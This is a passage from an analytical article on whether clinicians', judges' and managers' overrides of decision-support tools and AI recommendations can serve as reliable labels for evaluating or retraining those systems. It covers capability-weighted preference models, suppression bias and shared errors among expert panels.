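The results also depend on who judges the overrides. In seven of the 12 studies where the review identifies the judges, pharmacists did the judging without a physician. Judges generally compared the patient's chart with published guidelines. Alert rules often draw on guidelines too, so these judges may side with the alert even when an experienced doctor had a good reason to override it.

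An override can also be appropriate when the alert is correct. One of the most common reasons prescribers gave for overriding was "will monitor". A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs and orders extra blood tests has overridden the alert while accepting that the danger is real. Reviewers in many of the studies would count this as appropriate, although the alert was correct and may have prompted the tests. Poly and colleagues add that nobody had confirmed that the promised monitoring took place.

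Some evidence links the reviewers' judgments to patient safety. In one intensive care study in the review, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Identifying potential events also requires judgment, so the comparison is not wholly independent of the reviewers. Still, the sixfold difference suggests that they were identifying more than departures from rules.

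The table compares three individual studies whose results differ widely. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys, in clinics affiliated with two Boston hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covered eleven types of alert in two Riyadh hospitals. The third is the Seoul emergency department study by Park and colleagues, for which the table uses the wider, 48-hour definition of an override. Kappa, in the last column, measures how much the reviewers agreed beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.

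| Study | Alerts overridden | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate | Who judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 78.2% of 4,120 | 289 | 29.4% | A researcher and an attending physician | 0.93 |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | 95.2% of 4.4 million | 307 | 79.5% | Two clinical pharmacists | 0.71 (in a pilot) |
| Park and colleagues | 92.9% of 382 | 355 | 95.8% | A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse | 0.28 |

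If an evaluator had labeled every overridden alert as wrong, the reviewers would have disagreed with about 7 in 10 of those labels in Boston and 1 in 24 in Seoul.

The Seoul figure mostly reflects how often the alerts were wrong, so it is weaker support for using overrides as labels than it seems. The reviewers there also examined alerts that physicians had heeded, so their results give all three quantities in the formula. They judged 354 of the 382 alerts irrelevant to the patient, an error rate of 92.7%. Physicians overrode 340 of those 354, so s was 96%. They also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, so f was 54%. With only 28 relevant alerts, f could plausibly lie between 36% and 70%, but even 36% is about seven times the 5% assumed earlier.

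An evaluator who called every alert wrong without looking at the log would have been right 92.7% of the time. Among the alerts that physicians overrode, 95.8% were wrong. If the system had been wrong 20% of the time and the physicians had behaved the same way, only 31% of their overrides would have marked real errors.

The hospital's own log, which missed the re-entered orders, was less informative. The reviewers found that 93% of the alerts logged as overridden were irrelevant, as were 92.3% of those logged as heeded. The override field therefore contained almost no information about whether an alert was right.

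The reviewers' agreement in Seoul was only fair, with a kappa of 0.28 for whether the physician had responded appropriately and 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, so the reviewers may have agreed more than these figures suggest. They settled disagreements by discussion, but s and f depend on their verdicts. Because so few alerts were relevant, changing a few verdicts would change f considerably.

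In the Riyadh study, pharmacists judged separately whether each alert had appeared in line with its own rule and whether the physician had been right to override it. They answered yes to the first question for 246 of the 307 alerts and yes to the second for 244, so at least 183 alerts (60%) must have been both correct by the rule and rightly overridden. A developer would call these alerts correct when checking whether the software works as written, but wrong when checking whether it helps patients. An override can serve as a label only after the evaluator has decided which of these standards defines an error.

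The overall 79.5% in Riyadh also combines very different rates for different types of alert. Prescribers were right to override 32 of 37 alerts about duplicate drugs, but only 16 of 37 about newly recorded allergies. The sample contained about the same number of each common type, whereas duplicates made up 80% of all alerts in the hospitals. An evaluator who drew overrides at random from the log would therefore find a different overall share.

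In Boston, Cho and colleagues compared the 25 prescribers who overrode kidney alerts most often with prescribers who overrode them less often. The frequent group overrode 95.0% of alerts and the other group 78.9%, but similar shares of their reviewed overrides were appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%). If the reviewed samples are typical, the frequent group made about 27 justified and 68 unjustified overrides per 100 alerts, and the other group about 25 and 54, so about 14 of the frequent group's 16 extra overrides were unjustified. However, both groups were usually wrong to override, so an evaluator who discarded the frequent overriders as unreliable would have gained very little.

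### Overrides checked against later results

Reviewers reading a chart can share the prescriber's assumptions. Studies of hiring and bail have avoided this by comparing overrides with what happened afterwards.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed, because half of all completed jobs ended within 99 days and the firms had to pay for several weeks of training. The test contained useful information, since workers hired after a location adopted it stayed about 25% longer.

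The firms had no override button, so the researchers inferred overrides from the hiring records. They counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with those applicants and vacancies. The average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even after the researchers allowed for location, local unemployment and applicant quality.

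That comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show whether the individual exceptions were mistakes. To check this more directly, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired at the same workplace in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too noisy to rely on. If the managers had seen something in the red applicants that the test missed, the reds should have stayed longer.

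The managers might have been choosing people who would leave early but work faster. The researchers found no sign of this in the firms that recorded output per hour. A more serious problem is that the data did not include job offers. When a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager took a yellow one instead, the records showed an exception that the manager never chose to make. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this should happen less often. The result may not extend to skilled jobs, where an interview could reveal more.

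*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analyzed 37,855 pretrial release cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A risk tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall. By law, they were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime, which the study measured by new arrests.

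A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers wanted to, even if she agrees with its ranking of who is riskiest. To set such differences aside, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

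Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where an outcome is visible only for the action someone took. The researchers got around it by using the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the outcomes of their cases approximated what would happen if all such defendants went free. The researchers plotted release rates against misconduct rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

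The study found that the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the tool. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random.

In the earlier formula, random overriding means that s equals f, so the chance that an overridden output was wrong is e. For most of these judges, an override was therefore not useful evidence that the recommendation was wrong. For many, the recommendations they overrode were probably less likely to be wrong than the ones they followed. Overrides by the best 10% would be useful, but the study could estimate only how many such judges there were, and its results for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them. Years of experience would not have identified them either, since they had about as much as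 the other judges. They were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Evidence from child welfare is more favorable. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline where workers decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. A tool showed them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. The researchers could compare these with the scores it should have displayed. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

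The fault acted like planted errors in a real workplace, and s was higher than f for errors of this kind. It is weaker evidence about the tool's ordinary mistakes, because a score counted as wrong when it differed from the one the tool should have produced, and even a correctly calculated score can misjudge the danger to a child.

### Why the results differ

The child welfare workers probably had an advantage over the hiring managers. They knew what the caller had said and could look at the family's records, so they could have evidence that contradicted a faulty score. Economists use the term *private information* for what the expert knows and the software does not, and it is the usual reason for letting people override a machine.

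Private information helps only if experts use it well. Bail judges had a report with details that the tool ignored, and most used it badly. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial officers, which predict more. They also became harsher after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. Both groups used the information that the tool also had in much the same way, so the difference in skill seems to lie mainly in how they used the information the tool ignored.

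Fatigue better explains some of the drug-alert results. In the Riyadh hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Prescribers selected no reason for 37.7% of their overrides, and when they typed one in, 68% of the entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". People who respond to alerts this way will override the good ones along with the bad, which raises f. A poor system can therefore make its own labels less reliable, because its users stop reading the alerts.

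Fatigue fits the Boston results less well. Prescribers there received 197,288 alerts of all kinds over three years, or fewer than 40 a year each, though some saw far more. Their stated reasons suggest habit instead. In 180 of 250 reviewed overrides by physicians and nurse practitioners, the stated reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The reviewers judged only 32% of those 180 overrides appropriate. Overrides were more often justified when the prescriber was renewing a drug (36%) than starting a new one (5%).

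Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between the systems. In Seoul, 93% of the alerts were irrelevant, so physicians would have been right to override almost any of them. The bail judges were overriding a tool that predicted misconduct fairly well. The studies also used different reference standards: guidelines interpreted by a pharmacist or physician, the length of time a worker stayed in a job, a missed court date, and a corrected risk score. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable, and none can be used as the value of s or f for a new system.

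### Whether fewer overrides mean a better system

A falling override rate is an unreliable sign of success, although developers and hospitals often treat it as one. In the first formula, a fall in e, s or f will lower the rate. The table starts with 1,000 outputs from the worst system in the earlier example and shows three ways its override rate could drop from 16% to 12%.

| What changed | Override rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs that experts accepted |
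|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16% | 200 | 80 |
| The system makes fewer errors (e falls to 12.7%) | 12% | 127 | 51 |
| Experts catch fewer errors (s falls to 40%) | 12% | 200 | 120 |
| Experts stop rejecting correct outputs (f falls to 0) | 12% | 200 | 80 |

These three changes would look identical on a dashboard. But users are safer in the second row, and less safe in the third because 40 more errors get through.

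Judges' override rates have changed without any improvement in the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the temporary fall in overrides brought little benefit. The way a tool's output is presented can have a similar effect. McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that judges changed their bail decisions when an explicit recommendation accompanied the risk prediction, though the predictions stayed the same.

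In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) describe a scoring method that cut the override rate for AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. They present this as better agreement between the AI and clinicians. They tested the method on 6,689 heart and circulatory cases from a database of past hospital admissions, using the language model Qwen 2.5 to diagnose each case.

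A formula, not a clinician, determined whether each of these diagnoses counted as overridden. It added up three scores with different weights, and a total below a threshold counted as an override. One score was the model's stated confidence in its diagnosis, another was the similarity of its wording to the diagnosis in the hospital record, and the last was for length, with full marks for 30 to 100 characters. The model also rated how clearly it had explained itself, and that rating determined both the weights and the threshold.

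Take a diagnosis of suitable length with a confidence score of 0.9 and a similarity score of 0.1, the lowest that the method allows. If the model rates its own explanation as highly transparent, the total is:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

The threshold for that rating is 0.55, so the study counts the diagnosis as accepted, even though it barely resembles the one in the record. If the model gives its explanation a low rating, the weights change, the total drops to 0.51 and the threshold rises to 0.70, so the same diagnosis counts as overridden.

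Yu and colleagues set the thresholds by trial and error, and they attribute the fall from 87.64% to this tuning along with refinements to the model. Lowering a threshold reduces the number of "overrides" automatically, whether or not the diagnoses get any better. The finding that diagnoses with 90% to 99% confidence had an override rate of only 1.7% is also largely built in, because confidence is part of the score. (The paper prints the count behind that figure as 390 of 2,298, which would be 17%, but its overall total fits 1.7%.)

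The method could not be used in a clinic in this form, because it calculates the similarity score from the recorded diagnosis, which a doctor seeing a new patient does not have yet. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula's decisions with those of physicians working in real time, which would show whether the formula predicts what physicians do. To learn whether a lower override rate meant better diagnoses, they would also have to count the wrong diagnoses before and after the change, including those physicians accepted.

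## Turning overrides into scores or training data

Some developers use override logs to train a second model that predicts which outputs experts will override, then use its predictions to decide what users see. Others retrain the recommending system on the overrides, so a mistake some clinicians make alters the advice all of them receive. Both uses spread the log's errors further than a dashboard does. A misleading override rate on a dashboard may persuade a hospital to drop a good tool or keep a bad one, but it doesn't change what the tool recommends for the next patient.

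The override rate on a dashboard can overstate how often clinicians disagree with an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%), but in 650 of those cases they put off the decision without disputing the advice, saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

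### Predicting the next override

In December 2018, clinicians at a large New York hospital system ordered the shingles vaccine after 6.4% of the alerts suggesting it. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a model used to hide alerts that a clinician is likely to ignore. The team trained it on about two years of records covering 695,311 alerts and 780 clinicians. Each day, the model estimated whether clinicians would respond to the alerts for the next day's appointments. The software hid those that scored below a threshold meant to remove about half, and the model retrained on the newest data.

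The team switched the model on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. The model hid 43.7% of potential alerts, and clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with it on and 331 with it off. The small difference is encouraging, but there were only three weeks of each kind, and weekly orders varied by about 24 when the model was on, so the pilot could easily have missed a fall of several percent.

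The model predicts what the clinician will do, not whether the patient needs the vaccine. The clinician's own history influenced its predictions most, and clinicians' past response rates ranged from 0% to 92%. An alert is therefore less likely to appear for an eligible patient whose doctor habitually ignores alerts. Chen and colleagues note that they can't measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden alerts.

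*Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* describes similar models for drug alerts, trained on 6,453 prescriptions from a Taiwanese teaching hospital. According to the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, hiding alerts based on each prescriber's past responses has proved feasible in single-site studies.

A model that predicts overrides perfectly can still rank outputs in the wrong order. Suppose a system's recommendations of a familiar drug are wrong 20% of the time, and clinicians override 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, or 16% overall. Its recommendations of a new drug are wrong only 5% of the time, but clinicians are wary of the drug and override 60% of the wrong ones and 40% of the correct ones, or 41% overall. The model would give recommendations of the new drug a much higher risk of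 override, although recommendations of the familiar drug are wrong four times as often.

### A preference model for overrides

Singh and colleagues propose retraining the system that makes the recommendations itself. They have a commercial interest in the idea. Singh and Gupta lead Altitude, a venture-backed company building a platform to improve clinicians' performance. Altitude has advertised a job, *Virtual Physician*, whose duties include treating a small group of patients to generate feedback for the company's model.

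Their method starts from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which is also the usual basis for training chatbots on human preferences. It gives each option a hidden score, called its *reward*. The probability that someone prefers option A to option B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. With equal rewards, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

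*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern no set of scores can reproduce. It also cites a proof that comparisons between two options cannot identify how preferences vary among people, which would take rankings of three or more options. An override normally compares only two options, the recommendation and what the clinician did instead.

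In the version by Singh and colleagues, the reward of an action depends on the patient's condition and on how the organization is paid. They also add the clinician's *capability*, a number k from 0 to 1 that can differ between, say, heart failure and diabetes and can change over time. (Their symbol is the Greek letter kappa, which the previous section used for agreement between reviewers.) Capability determines a multiplier, β:

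β = β₀ + β₁k

P(clinician prefers the alternative to the recommendation) = σ(β × [R(alternative) − R(recommendation)])

Both β₀ and β₁ are positive, so even a clinician with no measured capability has some influence. A larger β makes choices follow the rewards more closely. Suppose the SGLT2 inhibitor in the heart-failure example is worth one point more than a referral, and β₀ and β₁ are both 1. A clinician with a capability of 0.9 would choose the drug 87% of the time, and one with a capability of 0.2 would choose it 77% of the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a multiplier in the same way for paid annotators, with 0 for someone who labels at random and 1 for someone who follows the standard model.

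For an acceptance, the formula compares the recommendation with a default, meaning what the clinician would have done without the advice:

P(accept) = σ(β × [R(recommendation) − R(default)])

An ordinary log does not contain the default, although the first judgment described earlier would supply it. Without the default, the developer has to guess how much the recommendation influenced an acceptance. That influence may be small. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% of the time when they did not.

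Finally, training looks for the rewards that maximize this total over all logged decisions:

sum of β × log P(decision)

Capability therefore counts twice, as the weight in front of the logarithm and inside the probability. This strongly affects which clinicians prevail when they disagree.

### Why a modification tells more than a rejection

Suppose the system recommends 10 mg of a drug and the clinician prescribes 5 mg. This change suggests that the system chose the right drug but too high a dose. If the clinician had referred the patient to a cardiologist instead, the override would not have revealed either point. Singh and colleagues therefore call modifications by highly capable clinicians the most informative kind of override.

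Their formulas do not yet use the extra information. The preference formula would treat the halved dose like any other preferred alternative, and they call it an open problem to develop methods that use closeness and direction. Direction is also easier to define for a dose than for a change from one drug to another. Closeness may partly reflect anchoring, since a doctor who would have prescribed 2 mg unprompted may settle on 5 mg after seeing a recommendation of 10 mg.

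Modifications may also be uncommon. In the kidney-disease study, clinicians said they would order a different dose in only 11 of the 742 overrides. Many planned to repeat a measurement or review the chart and had not yet chosen an alternative treatment.

### Estimating capability and reward together

The developer knows neither the true rewards nor each clinician's capability, and an estimate of either requires the other. Singh and colleagues alternate between them:

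1. Hold the rewards fixed and check how well they predict each clinician's decisions in a given area of medicine. Clinicians whose decisions they predict well receive high capability estimates.
2. Hold the capability estimates fixed and update the rewards, giving more weight to the clinicians with high estimates.
3. Repeat, since the new rewards change the capability estimates and the new estimates change the rewards.

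The plan is to update capability estimates every week and rewards every month. For the first four to eight weeks, guidelines would determine the recommendations and every override would have equal weight. The system would start with rough guesses of capability based on credentials, experience and specialty, and quickly revise them as decisions came in.

Related methods do work on paid annotators. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimated item scores and worker competence together. In its largest test, 4,091 workers had made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, and the real ages were known. Allowing for competence raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%. The benefit was much larger after the researchers added simulated workers who clicked at random, always chose the same side or deliberately answered wrongly. The ordinary Bradley-Terry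 model then performed substantially worse, while the methods that estimated competence declined less. But the added workers never made up more than 44.4% of the pool.

A log with only two possible responses also makes an annotator's expertise hard to measure. *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models on unreliable labels, ranked annotators correctly by expertise without seeing any correct answers, but on a task with two answer options it estimated one annotator's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. An evaluator who used that estimate as a weight would heavily undervalue the annotator, even with a correct ranking.

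### Suppression bias

The main reason to estimate clinicians' capability is to avoid what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. A recommendation may be correct but hard to carry out. If many clinicians reject it because they lack the skill, a model that weights every override equally will learn to stop making it. Patients who would have benefited then miss out, including those whose doctors could have followed it safely.

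In the heart-failure example, 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist because they are unsure how to start the SGLT2 inhibitor, and the other 15 choose the drug. If each decision has equal weight, the model ranks referral higher. In a second version of the example, experienced internists override the recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. The overall rate is 55%, which would fit a platform with 10 internists, 24 mid-career nurse practitioners and 16 early-career nurse practitioners who each receive the same number of recommendations.

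Singh and colleagues would take the internists' 15% override rate as evidence about the recommendation, and the rise from 15% to 80% as evidence about skill. They infer that the recommendation is right in about 85% of cases. This inference requires the internists to be nearly always right, whether they accept or override. If they caught only 30% of wrong recommendations and rejected 5% of correct ones, an override rate of 15% would mean that 40% of the recommendations were wrong.

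These rates are all hypothetical, but the situation is realistic. In the kidney-disease study, some clinicians who overrode the blood pressure alert commented that they were leaving the decision to another physician.

The preference model cannot reproduce its own example. If the drug has the higher reward and β is positive, the model predicts that every clinician will choose the drug more than half the time, however low their capability. In the model, low capability can make a nurse's choices more random, but it can't make her reject the better option 80% of the time. Her lack of skill consistently biases her towards referral, and β can't represent that bias because it only multiplies the rewards.

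BARP, one of the methods that Shejole and colleagues compare, adds an evaluator's bias for or against a group of items to the difference in scores. A similar term for how difficult an action is for a particular clinician would let a model account for a nurse avoiding a drug whose reward is high.

Singh and colleagues instead use a classifier to sort overrides by type. When the system updates the rewards, it gives less weight to overrides that the classifier attributes to lack of skill. But the classifier relies on the current estimates of reward and capability, which depend on its classifications. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established whether the classifications and both estimates will stabilize.

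### How much extra weight is enough

We can calculate how far capability weighting alone, without the classifier, would correct the error. Suppose 70% of clinicians override the recommendation and have a capability of 0.2, as in the original example. The paper gives no exact figure for the 30% who accept it, so assume 0.9. Assume too that every clinician receives the same number of recommendations and that the default is a referral.

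Let d be the drug's reward minus the referral's. In the training total, each acceptance contributes β × log σ(βd) and each override contributes β × log σ(−βd). At d = 0, where the two options are level, the slope of the first expression is β²/2 and the slope of the second is −β²/2. The total has a single peak, so training ranks the drug higher if the combined slope at zero is positive:

0.3 × (β₀ + 0.9β₁)² > 0.7 × (β₀ + 0.2β₁)²

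Taking square roots and rearranging gives approximately β₁ > 0.89β₀. If β₁ is smaller than that, the model still learns the wrong order, even though it has the right capability for every clinician. The table shows the two sides of the inequality with β₀ set to 1.

| β₁ | Weight of the 70% who override (β) | Weight of the 30% who accept (β) | Pull towards referral | Pull towards the drug | Ranked higher |
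|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Referral |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0.63 | Referral |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.01 | 1.08 | Drug |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.37 | 2.35 | Drug |

At β₁ = 1, the order would reverse if 72% of clinicians overrode instead of 70%. If capability entered the training total only once, the threshold would be much higher, and β₁ would have to exceed about 3.1 times β₀.

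*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training simulated robots on feedback from several experts. The method deliberately counts trust in each expert twice so that unreliable experts lose influence faster.

Singh and colleagues do not specify values for β₀ and β₁. A developer could choose a very large β₁ to be safe, but this would give a small group of clinicians most of the influence over the rewards, and any error they share would get the same extra weight.

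### How a mistaken majority can look competent

The calculation treated clinicians' capability as known. In practice, the system estimates capability from how well the current rewards predict a clinician's decisions, so a clinician who agrees with the model looks capable.

With the same 70% and 30% split, β₀ and β₁ both equal to 1, and equal starting weights, the first update ranks referral above the drug because most clinicians chose it. The system then estimates capability from how often clinicians' choices match the rewards. Those who referred the patient match every time, so the best estimate of their capability is 1, the maximum. Those who chose the drug never match, so their estimate falls to 0. In the next update, the pull towards referral is 0.7 × 2² = 2.8, compared with 0.3 × 1² = 0.3 for the drug. The majority's advantage has grown from about 2:1 to more than 9:1, and further rounds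 will not reverse it.

If the system starts with the correct capabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the same decisions lead to the opposite result. The drug comes out slightly ahead, the clinicians who chose it get a capability of 1, and the others get 0. The drug then stays ahead, with a pull of 1.2 compared with 0.7 for referral.

| Starting capabilities | First ranking | Capability of those who referred | Capability of those who chose the drug | Final ranking |
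|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | Referral | 1 | 0 | Referral |
| 0.2 for those who referred, 0.9 for the others | Drug | 0 | 1 | Drug |

Both results are stable, and the log is identical in both cases. The starting assumption decides which clinicians the system will call competent.

Hosseini and colleagues observed the same dependence in simulations where they knew the right answer. They started with equal trust in four experts and rewards of zero. The method found the right ranking in all 200 runs when three experts were reliable and one was adversarial, meaning that expert consistently preferred the worse option. With one reliable expert and three adversarial ones, it found the reverse ranking in all 200. They describe this as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". Experts who answered at random had little effect on the direction, so the harm came from consistent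 errors. When the researchers started from large random rewards, the method was right in 62.5% of runs with the adversarial majority, because the majority no longer determined the initial direction.

The simulation is harsher than most clinics, where few people are wrong every time. Real logs also cover many kinds of decision, and each capability estimate applies to a whole area of medicine. If the nurses who avoid the SGLT2 inhibitor also made erratic choices about diuretics and blood pressure drugs, their capability estimates would fall and the system might recover the right order. The method is most likely to succeed when the mistaken decision is a small part of the area and the clinicians who make it are visibly unreliable elsewhere. It is less likely to work for a nurse who cautiously refers every difficult case, because her choices may be highly predictable.

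Clinicians who accept nearly every recommendation have a similar advantage. The system recommends whichever action it currently gives the highest reward, so its rewards will usually predict acceptance. The early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them would fit those predictions well and so could receive a high capability estimate. Singh and colleagues say the capability model can detect such clinicians only once patient outcomes have accumulated.

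### The proposed check on outcomes

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this circularity could make the rewards settle on the clinicians' collective bias. They propose keeping patient outcomes out of training and using them to test the model afterwards. Developers would set aside some cases and check whether the actions the model rates highly are associated with better or worse outcomes. If the outcomes are worse, they would reject the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about which clinicians are capable.

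In the worked example, this could move the system from the first row of the table to the second. But the test has to show that referral caused the worse outcomes. If clinicians refer their sickest patients, those patients may do badly even where referral was right. Singh and colleagues name statistical methods that the test would need to separate the effect of a decision from the circumstances in which it was made, but they do not develop them. A test of the whole model could also miss a single bad ranking. If the model is right about most common decisions, its preferred actions may be associated with good outcomes overall even though it wrongly avoids one drug.

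Stronger initial assumptions help only if they are right. The obvious sources are credentials and years of experience, but experience did not distinguish the few bail judges in the previous section who overrode well from the many who overrode badly. According to Shejole and colleagues, the usual solution for paid annotators is to test them on questions with known answers, but such questions are often unavailable and are costly to ask.

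For teams that cannot build the full system, Singh and colleagues suggest weighting overrides by the expert's experience, credentials or past performance, and checking whether recommendations drift towards simpler actions. This drift would be a useful warning of suppression bias, although simpler treatment is sometimes better.

They wrote that validation of the framework's predictions was under way, but they appear to have published no results by early October 2026. Developers could run one test without waiting for patient outcomes by training on the same log from several starting capabilities. If the runs end with different recommendations, the overrides alone cannot determine which is right.

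## Why agreement among experts does not remove a shared error

When one expert's overrides are unreliable, taking the majority view of several experts works well against mistakes they make independently, such as misreading a lab result or clicking the wrong button. It doesn't work against a *shared error*, a mistake that many experts make on the same cases, for instance because they all learned the same outdated rule.

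### What a larger panel can remove

Suppose several experts judge whether each AI output is right or wrong. Each of them errs on 20% of cases, and one expert's errors have no connection with another's. A majority of three is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If five experts each err independently on 20% of cases, their majority is wrong on 5.8%. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority's error rate falls towards zero as the panel grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and errs independently.

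Now suppose that all the experts are wrong on the same 10% of cases. Each expert's overall error rate stays at 20% if each also errs independently on one in nine of the remaining cases.

| Experts on the panel | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, 10% of cases shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

No panel size brings the error rate in the last column below 10%, because the experts all make the same mistake on the shared cases and a majority vote can't correct it.

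The effect on scores is worse than the table suggests, because a shared error can rank a less accurate system first. For example, an evaluator might use a very large panel to compare two systems. System A is right in every case, while System B is right in 90% of cases and makes the experts' shared mistake in the other 10%. A scores 90% and B scores 100%. With a panel of three, random errors lower the scores to 86.9% and 96.9%, but B still leads by 10 points. Adding experts removes the noise and leaves the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. A developer who started with B and corrected its mistake would see its score drop.

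Shared errors are usually less complete than this. For example, each expert might have a 60% chance of being wrong about a difficult kind of patient. The majority of three experts would then be wrong 64.8% of the time, the majority of five 68.3%, and the majority of nine 73.3%. For these patients, a panel is less accurate than a single expert, and adding more experts makes it worse.

### Why agreement statistics miss it

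Researchers often report kappa, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, as evidence that their labels are sound:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The formula for kappa does not use the correct answers. If two experts agree on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and chance alone would produce agreement on 500, kappa is 0.8 whether they were right about all 900 or wrong about 100 of them.

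Shared errors can raise kappa. For two of the experts from the table, if right and wrong outputs are equally common and the experts' errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.36. If they share errors on 10% of cases, they agree on 82%, and kappa rises to 0.64. On a widely used scale, that moves them from "fair" to "substantial" agreement, although each expert is wrong as often as before. The answers they agree on are also less trustworthy, because 13.5% of them are wrong, compared with 5.9% when errors are independent.

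Efforts to raise agreement among raters can create a shared error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a university project that sorted television programs by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get their raters to agree and succeeded, but the labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

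A second group of raters helps only if it would make different mistakes. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) compared two ways of scoring software that links names in a text to the people or places they refer to. The software's precision was much higher when workers checked its answers than when researchers compared those answers with labels that workers had written in advance. The software may have deserved the higher score, since comparison with prewritten labels marks down answers that are close enough. The workers may also have approved plausible answers without much thought. The comparison can't show whether the higher score was deserved, because both sets of judgments came from essentially the same pool of online workers, as the researchers acknowledge.

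### What the Dawid-Skene method assumes

A more sophisticated approach is to give reliable experts more weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to do this when nobody knows the right answers:

1. Take the majority's answer in each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each expert's answers with these guesses to estimate how often that expert errs.
3. Recalculate the most probable answer in each case, giving more weight to experts with low estimated error rates.
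4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method works well when a few raters are careless or erratic. But it assumes that, given the true answer to a case, experts make mistakes independently of one another, which rules out shared errors.

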